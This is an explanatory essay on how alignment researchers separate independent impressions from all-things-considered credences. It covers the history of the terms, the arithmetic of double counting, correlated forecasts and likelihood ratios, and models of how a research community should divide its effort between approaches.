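# Inside views, independent impressions and all-things-considered credences in alignment research

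## What the terms mean and where they came from

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often keep two answers to the same question. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to the mere fact that others believe something. An *all-things-considered credence* is the probability they assign after weighing everything, including other people's beliefs and the chance that their own reasoning is wrong. The habit of separating the two spread from 2008 onwards through a few blogs and forums about careful reasoning and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The distinction overlaps confusingly with an older one from the psychology of forecasting, between the inside view and the outside view of a problem.

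An invented example shows how the two answers can differ. Joan is an alignment researcher, and on the same day two people ask about her AI timelines, meaning her forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Both want to know how likely it is that AI systems will be able to do all the research work of a leading AI laboratory by the end of 2032. At a seminar in the morning, Joan answers 50%. In the evening her sister asks, because Joan is considering a job offer that makes sense only if AI reaches that level after 2032, and Joan answers 35%.

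Joan reached the 50% through her own reasoning. She also knows that most of the colleagues whose judgement she respects would put the figure nearer 20%, and she has no good explanation of why they would all be wrong and she right. So if she had to bet, she would bet at about 35%. The people at the seminar wanted to know what her work on the question could add to theirs, and her sister wanted to know what to expect. Both answers are honest, because each addresses the question the listener had in mind, and Joan would give both numbers if anyone asked. But she could still mislead people by letting one number pass for the other. If she gave the seminar her 35% as the result of her own reasoning, her colleagues would mistake the part of it that came from their own opinions for new support.

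Joan's move from 50% to 35% is an example of *deference*, which means believing something, or believing it more, because someone else believes it. Deference is narrower than learning from other people. Nearly everything Joan knows about AI laboratories comes from *testimony*, meaning that she was told it and didn't check it or work it out herself. Suppose a colleague explains to her that experiments at the laboratories already queue for scarce chips, so a thousand extra AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue. If the argument persuades Joan, her independent impression falls, even though the idea came from somebody else. If the colleague just says "I'd put it at 20%", only her all-things-considered credence moves. Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, makes the same distinction in *Independent impressions* (2021). He writes that an impression can take in other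 people's reasons, so far as one knows them, "but not the mere fact that they believe what they believe".

### The inside view and the outside view

The older pair of terms comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In an article for *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman recalls stumbling on the distinction during a meeting, and says that he and Tversky later named the two approaches. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), a paper on how managers take risks, draws on the meeting, and the LessWrong post *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces the paper's account of it.

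In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. At a meeting about a year into the work, he asked everyone to write down how many more months the team needed to produce a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a team member who was an expert in curriculum development to think of other teams that had tried to build a curriculum where none existed, and to say how long they had taken from the stage this team had reached.

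The expert said that about 40% of those teams had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether their own team was better than the others. The expert thought it was, if anything, slightly below average in resources and potential. Nobody disputed that these figures were relevant, but the team dropped the subject without acting on them. It finished the textbook about eight years later, but by then Kahneman had left and the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and no school ever used it.

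The estimates on the slips of paper were *inside views*. An inside view is a judgement reached by reasoning about the particular case and how it works, which here meant the chapters still to write, the people available to write them and the pace so far. Kahneman and Lovallo blamed inside views for overoptimistic forecasts, because they tie the prediction to a plan or scenario, and plans seldom allow for things nobody thought of. An *outside view*, in the original sense, is a judgement based on how a class of similar cases turned out. Kahneman's questions took the expert through the steps of forming one. The first step is to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases whose outcomes are used to predict the new one, which here was teams starting a curriculum from nothing, at a comparable stage. The next is to recall how those cases ended, and the last is to ask whether this case differs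 from them in a way that should shift the forecast.

One project can illustrate a method but can hardly establish it, and this one became famous partly because it ended the way the expert's figures suggested it would. The expert had also handed in an estimate. In Kahneman's retelling, he took the inside view along with everyone else, minutes before he produced the statistics that contradicted it, although he already knew them. To take the outside view, he needed to consider a different question, but he didn't need anyone else's opinion.

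### Two distinctions, four combinations

The inside and outside views in the curriculum story differ in the kind of reasoning behind a forecast. An inside view works through the mechanism, while an outside view compares similar cases. Joan's two answers differ in whose judgement the forecast rests on. People confuse the two distinctions because "outside view" sounds like a view from outside one's own head. But a base rate (the share of cases in a reference class that turned out a certain way) is an outside view even when Joan chose the class and counted the cases herself, and it is then part of her independent impression.

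Joan's 50% already included a base rate. Her reasoning about how AI research works had led her to 65%. She then checked past predictions that machines would take over all the work of some occupation within a few years, found that few had come true on time, and lowered her estimate to 50%. She had not yet taken into account anyone else's opinion on her question. The table uses her case to illustrate all four combinations, and every example in it is invented.

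| | Joan's own judgement | Someone else's judgement, taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning from the mechanism (inside view)** | Joan works out how much AI could speed up its own development and where shortages of chips would slow it, and arrives at 65%. | A colleague has a detailed model of AI research that Joan cannot follow. She moves towards its forecast because she trusts the colleague. |
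| **Reasoning from similar cases (outside view)** | Joan counts how often past predictions of full automation came true on time, and lowers her figure to 50%. | A forecaster with a good record arrives at 20% from a set of past cases that Joan has not seen. She moves towards 20% because of the record. |

Joan's independent impression draws on everything in the left-hand column, and her all-things-considered credence draws on both columns. An item can also change columns. If Joan examined the forecaster's cases, agreed that they were the right ones and redid the count, she would be relying on the forecaster's reasons rather than the forecaster's word.

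Aird made the same point when a reader proposed renaming the pair "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs". He was tempted, but feared that the names would sound too much like inside and outside views, since "independent impressions can be based on outside views" and other people may disagree with you because of their inside views. Those two cases are the lower left and upper right cells of the table. He also objected that "outside belief" suggests a belief based only on other people's opinions, whereas an all-things-considered belief also takes in one's own impression. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" have since gained so many further meanings that, according to EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, some writers would rather drop them.

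The same distinction applies to Kahneman's committee. The expert knew the figures on other teams himself, while everyone else in the room relied on his testimony for them. But the others heard facts about past cases and could follow the reasoning, so any of them could have used those facts to form an independent impression. If the expert had said only "I now think eight years", they could have relied only on their trust in him.

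### How the idea got its names

The distinction between impressions and beliefs began as a complaint about missing vocabulary. In April 2008 the programmer Hal Finney posted *Conformity Questions* (Finney, 2008) on Overcoming Bias, a group blog to which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also contributed. The post discussed the classic experiments in which a subject must judge something plainly visible after everyone else in a group has given the same wrong answer. A quarter of the subjects never went along with the group in twelve trials, and only 5% went along every time. Finney was dismayed that they conformed so little. He argued that when eight people say your perceptions are wrong, they are usually right, and you should conform.

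A reader, Rolf Nelson, commented that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Independent impression*). Finney (2008) devoted a post, *Naming Beliefs*, to the remark, using the example of guessing the number of beans in a jar to explain why the missing term mattered. When people call out their guesses in turn, earlier guesses influence later ones, perhaps without the guessers noticing, and the group does worse. The answers are more accurate on average if everyone writes down a guess before hearing the others.

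Finney favoured conforming, and he thought unadjusted opinions were valuable to "majoritarians", people who adopt the majority view, as well as to everyone else. As the bean jar shows, a person who wants to follow the crowd needs a crowd whose members have each looked at the jar. The distinction was therefore originally at least as much a way to keep deference workable as a way to encourage independent thinking.

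A comment under the post reached the same conclusion by defending hypocrisy. The commenter suggested that someone who argues for an unpopular position while following the majority in practice helps everyone, because the position might otherwise not be heard. Having separate terms for the two kinds of belief makes the hypocrisy unnecessary. Joan can say openly that she argues for 50% in the seminar but plans her career around 35%.

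Finney asked readers for names. According to the EA Forum entry, Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression", while Hanson suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". Anna Salamon and several others seconded "independent impression", but the thread ended without a clear winner.

Salamon returned to the idea the next year in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (Salamon and Rayhawk, 2009), a post on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias. Salamon and Rayhawk looked for habits that would let accurate beliefs spread through a community while containing inaccurate ones, as hand-washing contains germs, even when the people passing them on cannot tell which are which. One candidate was to pass on only what you have verified yourself. That would stop a bad idea from surviving merely because many people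 already hold it, but nobody can check more than a tiny share of what they believe, so a great deal of information would be lost. Nelson's suggestion seemed to them to offer the same protection while losing less information. People could share both kinds of belief, provided they marked which was which, and so learn from each other's evidence without counting the same evidence repeatedly.

Their definition was stricter than the one that later became usual. For Salamon and Rayhawk, an "individual impression" rests only on evidence that the person has verified. Joan may have read a published figure for the cost of training a large AI system and never checked it. The 2009 definition excludes that figure from her impression, but Aird's allows it because she is using it as evidence, not deferring to anyone's opinion on the question she is trying to answer. Hanson replied at the time that evidence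 comes in many degrees of indirectness, with no obvious cutoff.

For some years after that, the idea rarely appeared in writing. *What epistemic hygiene norms should there be?* (Sotala, 2012), a LessWrong post on habits for local discussion groups, advises separating impressions from beliefs in almost the same words used in 2009.

Katja Grace, who had founded AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, revived the distinction in two posts in 2017. The second, *Impression track records* (Grace, 2017), defined an impression as one's own sense of what seems true before taking other people's views into account, and a belief as "what you would actually bet on". In her example, a friend's new project strikes you as stupid and doomed, but several other friends who work on similar things are excited about it. You conclude that it will probably succeed, so your belief is that the project is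 promising, even though your impression is still that it is unpromising.

Grace wondered whether people should keep separate scores for their impressions and their beliefs. She reasoned that forming good first judgements and combining everybody's judgements into a good overall one might be different skills, which a single score would blur. She also noticed that people have an incentive not to share their impressions. If your impression differs from your belief, you already suspect that the impression is wrong, so advertising it will probably make you look worse. Yet others may most need scores for impressions, because anyone forming a belief has to decide how much weight each source deserves, and that is easier to learn from each source's own record than from the records of people who have already combined several sources.

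About a month later Gregory Lewis arrived at the same distinction on his own. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that one's own impression should count for no more than anyone else's, and this left him with a practical problem, *double counting*, which means treating the same evidence as new when it arrives again through another person. A reader quoted his worked example in the forum discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Adam gives a claim a credence of 0.8 and Beatrice gives it 0.4. Beatrice, being modest, moves to the midpoint and announces 0.6. Now Charlie comes along. His own reasoning also yields 0.4, and he averages it with the two numbers he has heard:

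(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

Had Beatrice announced what she thought before adjusting, he would have got

(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.53

The first result is too high because Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times, once directly and another half inside Beatrice's number. Lewis proposed that people say which number they are giving. Someone can report a credence of 0.8 "by my lights" and 0.6 "all things considered". He found it ironic that the "by my lights" number is usually more helpful to publish, since it lets other people do their own modest averaging, while the "all things considered" number is mostly for private use.

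Claire Zabel answered that people she knew already used the less clunky terms "impressions" and "beliefs" for these two things. She thought it best to state both numbers, but if she could hear only one, she preferred the impression to the adjusted figure. Lewis wished he had known the terms earlier. He thought "impression" worked very well but doubted that anyone outside the community that used "belief" this way would understand it to mean the adjusted number. This fit the experience of another participant, who had long reported both kinds of credence but had no words for them and so usually gave a long explanation.

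The same discussion also mixed the new pair of terms with Kahneman's. Lewis had described the credence by one's own lights as a personal "inside view", and Zabel spoke of stating one's "inside view" or "outside view" when she meant the unadjusted or adjusted number. One commenter objected that a credence by my lights may rest on putting the question in a reference class, which everybody calls outside-view reasoning and which involves no deference. Another said that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, usually contrasted a person's "inside-view model" with that person's "belief", which allowed for errors in the model, base rates and peers' opinions in one step. The commenter suggested splitting that step to give three stages: the model, a private judgement corrected for base rates and possible error, and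 a belief that also takes peers into account. Joan's 65%, 50% and 35% correspond to those stages. The two-term vocabularies classify her 50% differently, because Aird's definition makes it an independent impression, while MIRI's usage would have made it a partial adjustment from the model towards a belief.

Aird claimed no originality for his September 2021 post. He wanted a short, clear page to link to whenever he told someone that he was giving his independent impression, or asked which kind of opinion they had just given him. The post settled the term, at least on the Effective Altruism Forum, where an editor added it to the site's wiki almost at once. Aird also described the norms he tries to follow. He tries to keep track of his impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when he knows that people with more expertise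 disagree, and to be clear about which of the two he is reporting. He tries always to use his all-things-considered beliefs when making decisions.

One reason he gave for these norms was to avoid *information cascades*, in which people adopt the views they hear around them and repeat them as their own findings, so that wide agreement may rest on very little evidence. He illustrated the norms with one of his own views. It seemed plausible to him that humanity is more likely to end up in a dystopia it can never escape than to go extinct, and that such dystopias deserve more attention than they get. Few people who had thought hard about such risks appeared to agree, so he moved his all-things-considered belief some way towards theirs and used that belief to guide his research and career. He still sometimes mentioned his independent impression, because a community whose members never shared such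 impressions might become too certain and too uniform.

The norm about decisions drew the most resistance. A commenter argued that people should often let their impressions guide their research and careers. If everyone did, the community's work would be spread out roughly as its members' impressions are, whereas people who all act on a similar adjusted belief may crowd into whichever scenario looks most likely. People also find it easier to care about work that makes sense to them, and they understand their own view in more detail than a borrowed one. Someone who defers may later learn, from talking to the person they deferred to, that the borrowed view never supported what they did.

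Aird accepted the last two points but pushed back on the first. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about which problem matters most but respect each other's judgement, and Alice is much better suited to Bob's problem. It may then be best, on both their views, for them to swap. He added that it would be very inefficient for everybody to form a well-informed impression on every question relevant to their career. He also thought that acting on similar beliefs need not lead to crowding if people keep track of how uncertain those beliefs are and treat the community's work as a portfolio. The commenter agreed that these were good points but replied that a portfolio also requires somebody who can see where everyone is already working.

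## What probability theory says about which number to report

Aird and his critics disagreed about which belief a person should act on. Which belief to tell other people is a separate question, and we can answer much of it with simple arithmetic.

A LessWrong post from June 2026 adds an expert to the story of people guessing the number of beans in a jar. Someone collects the guesses on a sheet of paper, and a novice has already written 1,000. The world's leading expert on counting beans is about to write 5,000, but sees the 1,000, decides that 5,000 is probably too high, and writes 3,000. The expert's own guess may well be more accurate as a result. But the average of the two numbers on the sheet is now 2,000, when the unadjusted guesses would have given 3,000, and the novice's opinion has three quarters of the weight.

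### How adjusted reports lose information

Suppose three researchers, Priya, Tom and Lena, each privately estimate how many years AI will take to reach some level of ability. Their estimates are 2, 6 and 7 years. The estimates are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, so the group's best estimate is the plain average, 5 years.

The researchers speak in turn, and each reports the average of all the private estimates so far. Priya says 2. Tom averages her 2 with his own 6 and says 4. Lena works out that Tom must have started from 6, averages 2 and 6 with her own 7, and says 5. Each report is the best estimate its speaker could have given at that moment, but a listener who treats the reports as three separate opinions will average 2, 4 and 5 and get 3.67 instead of 5.

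The error comes from double counting. Priya's estimate makes up all of her own report, half of Tom's and a third of Lena's, so its weight in the listener's average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.61.

| | Private estimate | Report | Weight of the private estimate in the listener's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Tom | 6 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Lena | 7 | 5 | 0.11 |

Unequal weights waste evidence even when the person who spoke first happens to be right. The expected squared error of a weighted average of independent estimates is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1/3 with equal weights and about 0.46 with these. Since 1 divided by 0.46 is about 2.2, the listener has heard three estimates but is only as accurate as someone who weighted about 2.2 estimates equally.

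In larger groups the same procedure wastes a larger share of the evidence. With n speakers, the average of the reports is worth n²/(2n − H) independent estimates, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Twenty speakers are worth about 11 independent estimates, and as the group grows the number approaches half the group's size. That loss is bad but not ruinous. The uneven influence is more worrying, because in the group of twenty the first speaker's estimate counts about 72 times as much as the last speaker's, purely because of the speaking order.

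All this assumes that the speakers correct for overlap between the reports they hear. If Lena had averaged the two reports with her own 7, she would have said 4.33, making the same mistake as Charlie in Lewis's example. People can also double-count their own opinions when they hear them back in someone else's report. A draft entry for *EA Concepts*, a set of short explanations for newcomers to effective altruism, describes two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron tells Max that he puts the chance of rain at 60%. Max had thought 80%, so he moves to 70% and reports that to Aaron. Aaron averages Max's 70% with his own 60% and ends at 65%, because Max's figure already included Aaron's opinion.

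*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that illustrates how a group can become less accurate when everyone defers to the same source. Committees voted over sixty rounds on which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private hint that was right 65% of the time. In some committees, every member also saw the same "expert" hint, which was right 70% of the time. When the two hints disagree, a member who wants to give the answer most likely to be right should follow the expert. But if fifteen members all vote on their private hints, the majority is right about 89% of the time, while a committee whose members all follow the expert is right only 70% of the time.

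When their own hint disagreed with the expert's, members of the fifteen-person committees followed the expert about two times in three, which was enough for the expert's hint to decide every vote. These committees chose the right box 67.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for committees of the same size that never saw an expert hint. In seven-person committees the expert made no significant difference, largely because members without an expert often voted against their own hints and did worse than they could have. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest letting only some members hear the expert, or agreeing in advance who will follow the expert; with these hints, the ideal number of followers is one.

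In the experiment, following the expert made each member's best guess more accurate but made the large committees less accurate. Researchers who exchange probabilities and arguments should lose less accuracy than these committees did, because a vote doesn't show how sure the voter is.

### When the listener knows who has heard whom

The example of the three researchers also offers a good defence of reporting adjusted beliefs. Lena's report of 5 was the right answer. A listener who knew that she had heard the other two reports and fully accounted for them could adopt her number and ignore theirs. The private estimates can also be recovered. Tom's 4 is the average of Priya's 2 and his own private estimate, which must therefore be 6, and Lena's can be worked out the same way. The error came entirely from treating the three reports as independent.

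Combining reports is harder when they don't form a single chain. Suppose Tom and Lena have each heard Priya but not each other. Tom still says 4, but Lena now averages 2 and 7 and says 4.5. Neither of their reports is the right answer, and the average of all three reports is only 3.5. To recover the 5, the listener has to give Tom's and Lena's reports a weight of 2/3 each and Priya's a weight of −1/3. The negative weight removes the extra copy of Priya's opinion contained in the other two reports. So a higher number from Priya, with the other reports unchanged, should lower the listener's estimate.

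Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, proved that in most natural arrangements other than the single line, fully rational people must "anti-imitate" some of those they observe, which means subtracting those people's views. Hardly anyone reasons this way in ordinary life. A researcher who has read six forecasts will seldom know which forecasters had read the others, let alone subtract one of the forecasts.

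People have trouble correcting for overlap between reports even in the laboratory. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann scored subjects on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. In the main version of the task the median score was 0.68, against 0.05 for a comparison group whose reports did not overlap. Raising the stakes only lowered the median to 0.65, but a simpler version of the task lowered it to 0. This suggests many people can make the correction when the structure is simple enough to see, but the overlap in ten years of conversations about AI timelines is much harder to trace.

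*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem about an idealized case in which two people start with the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and then see different evidence. If their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both numbers, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

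Aumann illustrates the theorem with two people who have each seen one toss of a coin whose bias, as far as they know, could be anything. One saw heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other saw tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many tosses the other had seen, agreement would take longer, because 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses. They would have to keep exchanging revised numbers until the numbers matched.

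The theorem fails if the two merely know each other's numbers, as Aumann's counterexample shows. A card bears a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and Ann and Bill each estimate the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. Ann knows only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Bill knows only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann says 1/2 and Bill, who has ruled out the 4, says 1/3. Each could have predicted the other's number, yet they disagree. If they keep talking, they reach agreement. Ann learns from Bill's 1/3 that the card isn't the 4. If she knew it was in the upper pair, she would now conclude that it was the 3 and drop to zero. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Bill learns that the card is a 1 or a 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

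A bare adjusted number can carry a surprising amount of information, provided that both people reason flawlessly, trust each other to do so, and began from the same prior. Aumann doubted how well these conditions fit real people. He noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and suggested as one explanation that each may suspect the other of systematic bias in handling evidence. He also thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect way to exchange information, but not if the difference lies in the priors themselves. Two alignment researchers who give different probabilities of catastrophe may well have different priors.

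### Impressions overlap too

Reporting impressions avoids the difficulty of untangling adjusted beliefs. It works perfectly in the example of the three researchers, but only because their errors are unrelated in that example. Real researchers read the same papers, learn the same methods and hear the same arguments. Aird's definition of an independent impression excludes deference but allows shared reasons. If twenty people all rely on one chart of computing costs and the chart is wrong, their sincere impressions will all be wrong in the same direction.

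A short formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n people give estimates that are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that everybody makes the same error. The expected squared error of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. For m independent estimates it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

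m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.3, twenty impressions are worth 20/6.7, or about 3 independent ones. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. A thousand impressions with the same correlation are worth 3.3. The result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which calls the upper bounds on what such sources can provide "remarkably low".

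The 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement of alignment researchers. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, says that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which would put r between about 0.26 and 0.44. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect much higher figures, but these are correlations between forecasts, while r is the correlation between forecasters' errors. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of sports and economic forecasters found correlations above 0.8. Good forecasters' numbers correlate partly because they all track the truth, so one can't put 0.8 into the formula and conclude that a panel of economists is worth only slightly more than one economist.

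The formula also affects which advisers are worth asking. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Robin Hogarth, who found that adding an adviser whose judgements are less correlated with the rest of the panel can be better than adding the most accurate adviser available. Joan's colleagues might therefore learn more from a competent economist who has never attended their seminar than from another excellent regular.

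Averaging impressions also gives shared information too much weight, however many people take part. Suppose twenty people have all read a report that points to 10 years, and each also has private evidence, which across the group points to 20 on average. If each person gives the report and their private evidence equal weight, the impressions will average 15. The ideal estimate would count the report once and each piece of private evidence once, which gives (10 + 20 × 20)/21, or about 19.5. With two hundred people, the average would still be 15, while the ideal estimate would be even closer to 20. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2025) makes the general point that this kind of bias does not shrink as the crowd grows.

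Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, reduce the bias with a method they call "pivoting". Each person gives their own best judgement and also guesses the average of everybody else's. In the example, a participant knows that the others have read the report, but knows nothing about their private evidence and can only expect it to agree with her own overall estimate. Her guess about the others therefore falls between the report's 10 and her own figure, and across the group the guesses average 12.5. Because this is below the average judgement of 15, an analyst can tell that the shared report is lowering the estimates. If the analyst also knows how much weight people give the report, she can work back to the 10 and the 20 and recombine them correctly.

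In several studies the method significantly outperformed the simple average. But even in the coin experiments, where Palley and Soll controlled who saw what, a basic version that needs less knowledge of the weights helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when it was very lopsided. This was apparently because some participants came in expecting coins to be fair and pulled their answers towards 50%. No experimenter controls what alignment researchers have read, so an analyst would have to estimate how much they rely on shared sources. Still, the extra question takes little effort to ask, and it provides information that neither an impression nor an all-things-considered credence provides by itself.

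### Reporting the evidence instead

A third option is to report how far the evidence moved you. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Salamon and Rayhawk recommend exchanging these ratios in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, and use another coin example to explain why.

Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is unfair, in which case it comes up heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times. Jane sees five heads and concludes that the coin is unfair with a probability of 65%. James sees four heads and a tail and concludes 39%. Together they should be more suspicious than either is alone, because both started at 20% and both saw evidence that raised that probability. The average of their answers, 52%, is therefore much too low.

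Jane's flips were about 7.6 times as probable with an unfair coin as with a fair one, and James's about 2.5 times. Multiplying these ratios gives about 19 to 1 in favour of an unfair coin. Jane and James both started with odds of 1 to 4 that the coin was unfair, so they end near 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Averaging their beliefs gave the wrong answer because it counted their shared starting point twice, once in each number.

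Salamon and Rayhawk also give an everyday version. You think Jack is brilliant, and a friend says he is probably above average but not exceptional. The friend's belief should lower your opinion if they have worked with Jack for years, but the same belief should raise it if they met him once, were impressed, and are holding back only because most people aren't brilliant.

The June 2026 post applies the idea to "P(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will end in catastrophe, usually human extinction. Its author, whose own two numbers for doom are far apart, argues that both usually distract from what people could learn from each other. In the post's example, a man called Gloomer, who is gloomy by temperament, starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Then he learns of a promising alignment technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. Asked for his probability,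 he says 90%, and a listener who started at 50% and averages the two becomes more pessimistic. But Gloomer's odds have fallen by a factor of 11, so the evidence he has to share favours survival by 11 to 1. If the listener accepted that ratio instead, their probability of extinction would drop to about 8%.

That is a very large update to make on the word of someone whose judgement about AI one has just had reason to doubt. The 11 is Gloomer's own estimate of how strongly the news bears on extinction, and someone who understands the technique better might say 2. A ratio leaves out a person's prior, but it still depends on how well they weigh evidence. It is also harder to check than a probability, because one can eventually check whether someone's 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, while Gloomer has no comparable way to find out whether 11 was the right number.

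Ratios are also more vulnerable to double counting than averages are. Suppose Jane and James had watched the same five heads. Each would report a ratio of 7.6, and a listener who multiplied the ratios would arrive at 94%. The right answer is still 65%, which is what averaging their beliefs would have given. Multiplying is correct when two people's evidence is separate, and averaging is correct when it is identical and they have read it equally well. Most pairs of researchers fall somewhere in between. Salamon and Rayhawk themselves warn about double counting, as does *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, a later post that proposes making the ratios a habit. The post asks whether people could state the strength of only the evidence that is new to the listener. They could, but only if they knew what the listener had already heard.

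Bottom-line numbers are at least quick to give, and *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking for one is a good way to find out what to discuss. If someone developing AI at a leading company answers less than 1%, the conversation should probably begin with the arguments for risk, and if the answer is 80%, it can go straight to what that person ought to be doing. The post grants that the number is of little use between two people who both know the basics. When the number is only used to choose a topic, it hardly matters whether the person gives an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence, since nobody will average it with other answers.

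Sometimes no number conveys what a person has learned. Suppose two people each look at one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Both say 50%. Their credences are common knowledge and, as Aumann's theorem requires, equal, and neither person has deferred to the other. Both likelihood ratios are 1, because seeing one coin doesn't change the probability that the two match. They would learn nothing by exchanging credences or ratios, but if one of them says "mine was heads", the other knows whether the coins match.

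## Models of how a research community divides its effort

The commenter who argued with Aird about careers feared that people who all act on the same adjusted belief would crowd into the same work. Philosophers of science have modeled this problem since at least 1990. In the simplest models, a community can do badly even when every member holds the most accurate belief available.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) uses the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, to introduce the problem. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. Kitcher imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence supported it to a degree of 0.51 and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported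 theory, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all abandon it as soon as they hear the result. Each has followed the evidence, but anyone responsible for chemistry as a whole would have wanted some chemists working on each theory throughout.

A field can benefit from dividing its effort even when the evidence is less evenly balanced. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher argues that geology was better off with this stubborn minority, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

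### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem and each choose one of two approaches, A and B. Exactly one approach is right, and given the evidence, the probability that it is A is 0.7. Each researcher on the right approach has a 0.3 chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. Researchers on the wrong approach always fail.

If all ten choose A, they will almost certainly solve the problem if A is right, since the chance that all ten fail is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. But they are certain to fail if B is right, so their overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.97, or 0.68. With six people on A and four on B, the chance is

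0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 0.85

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 |

The first researcher on B adds nine percentage points to the group's chance of finding the answer. The tenth researcher on A adds less than one point, because the other nine researchers will probably find the answer if A can provide one.

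Kitcher derives a formula for the best split when returns diminish in this way. If N researchers choose between approaches with probabilities p and q, the best number to put on the likelier one is

N/2 + ln(p/q)/(2k)

where k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. Here k is about 0.36 and the formula gives 6.2. So the group should start from an even split and move some people towards the likelier approach, and the move is fairly small because it depends on the logarithm of the odds. In this example, at least one person should work on B unless A is more than about 96% likely to be right.

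Now suppose that all ten researchers reached the 0.7 after hearing each other's opinions, and that beforehand seven favoured A and three favoured B. The three would make their beliefs more accurate by deferring. But if everyone then works on the approach they think likelier, the group's chance of success is 0.68, compared with 0.84 if they all follow their independent impressions. This is the main argument for acting on one's own model, and it depends on the impressions differing enough. If all ten had privately put A somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, they would all have worked on A even if they had followed their impressions.

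The group could also do slightly better than 0.84 if everyone had a credence of 0.7 in A but four people agreed to work on B. Kitcher considers this solution, which separates believing a theory from pursuing it, but points out that a scientist who only wants to reach the truth personally has no reason to volunteer. In the example, she would have a 21% chance of solving the problem by working on A and a 9% chance by working on B. She has a reason to choose B only if she cares whether somebody finds the answer and takes into account what the others are doing. A LessWrong reply to Kitcher, *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, argues that people who sought only the truth would explore both theories anyway. That is plausible if they want the truth to be found by anyone, but much less plausible if each wants to be the one working on the true theory.

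### How credit spreads people out

Selfish scientists can also end up dividing the work. Kitcher imagines scientists who want only to win a prize, with everyone on the successful approach equally likely to get it. If nine of the ten researchers are on A, each of the nine has about a 7.5% chance of the prize but would have 7.7% on B, so one of them moves. Once eight are on A and two on B, nobody can gain by switching. The group's chance of success is then 0.81, which is not quite the best possible but is well above the 0.68 of the high-minded scientists who all chose A.

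This stops working when an approach needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything. A researcher who switched from A to B alone would achieve nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director, who can move a whole team at once.

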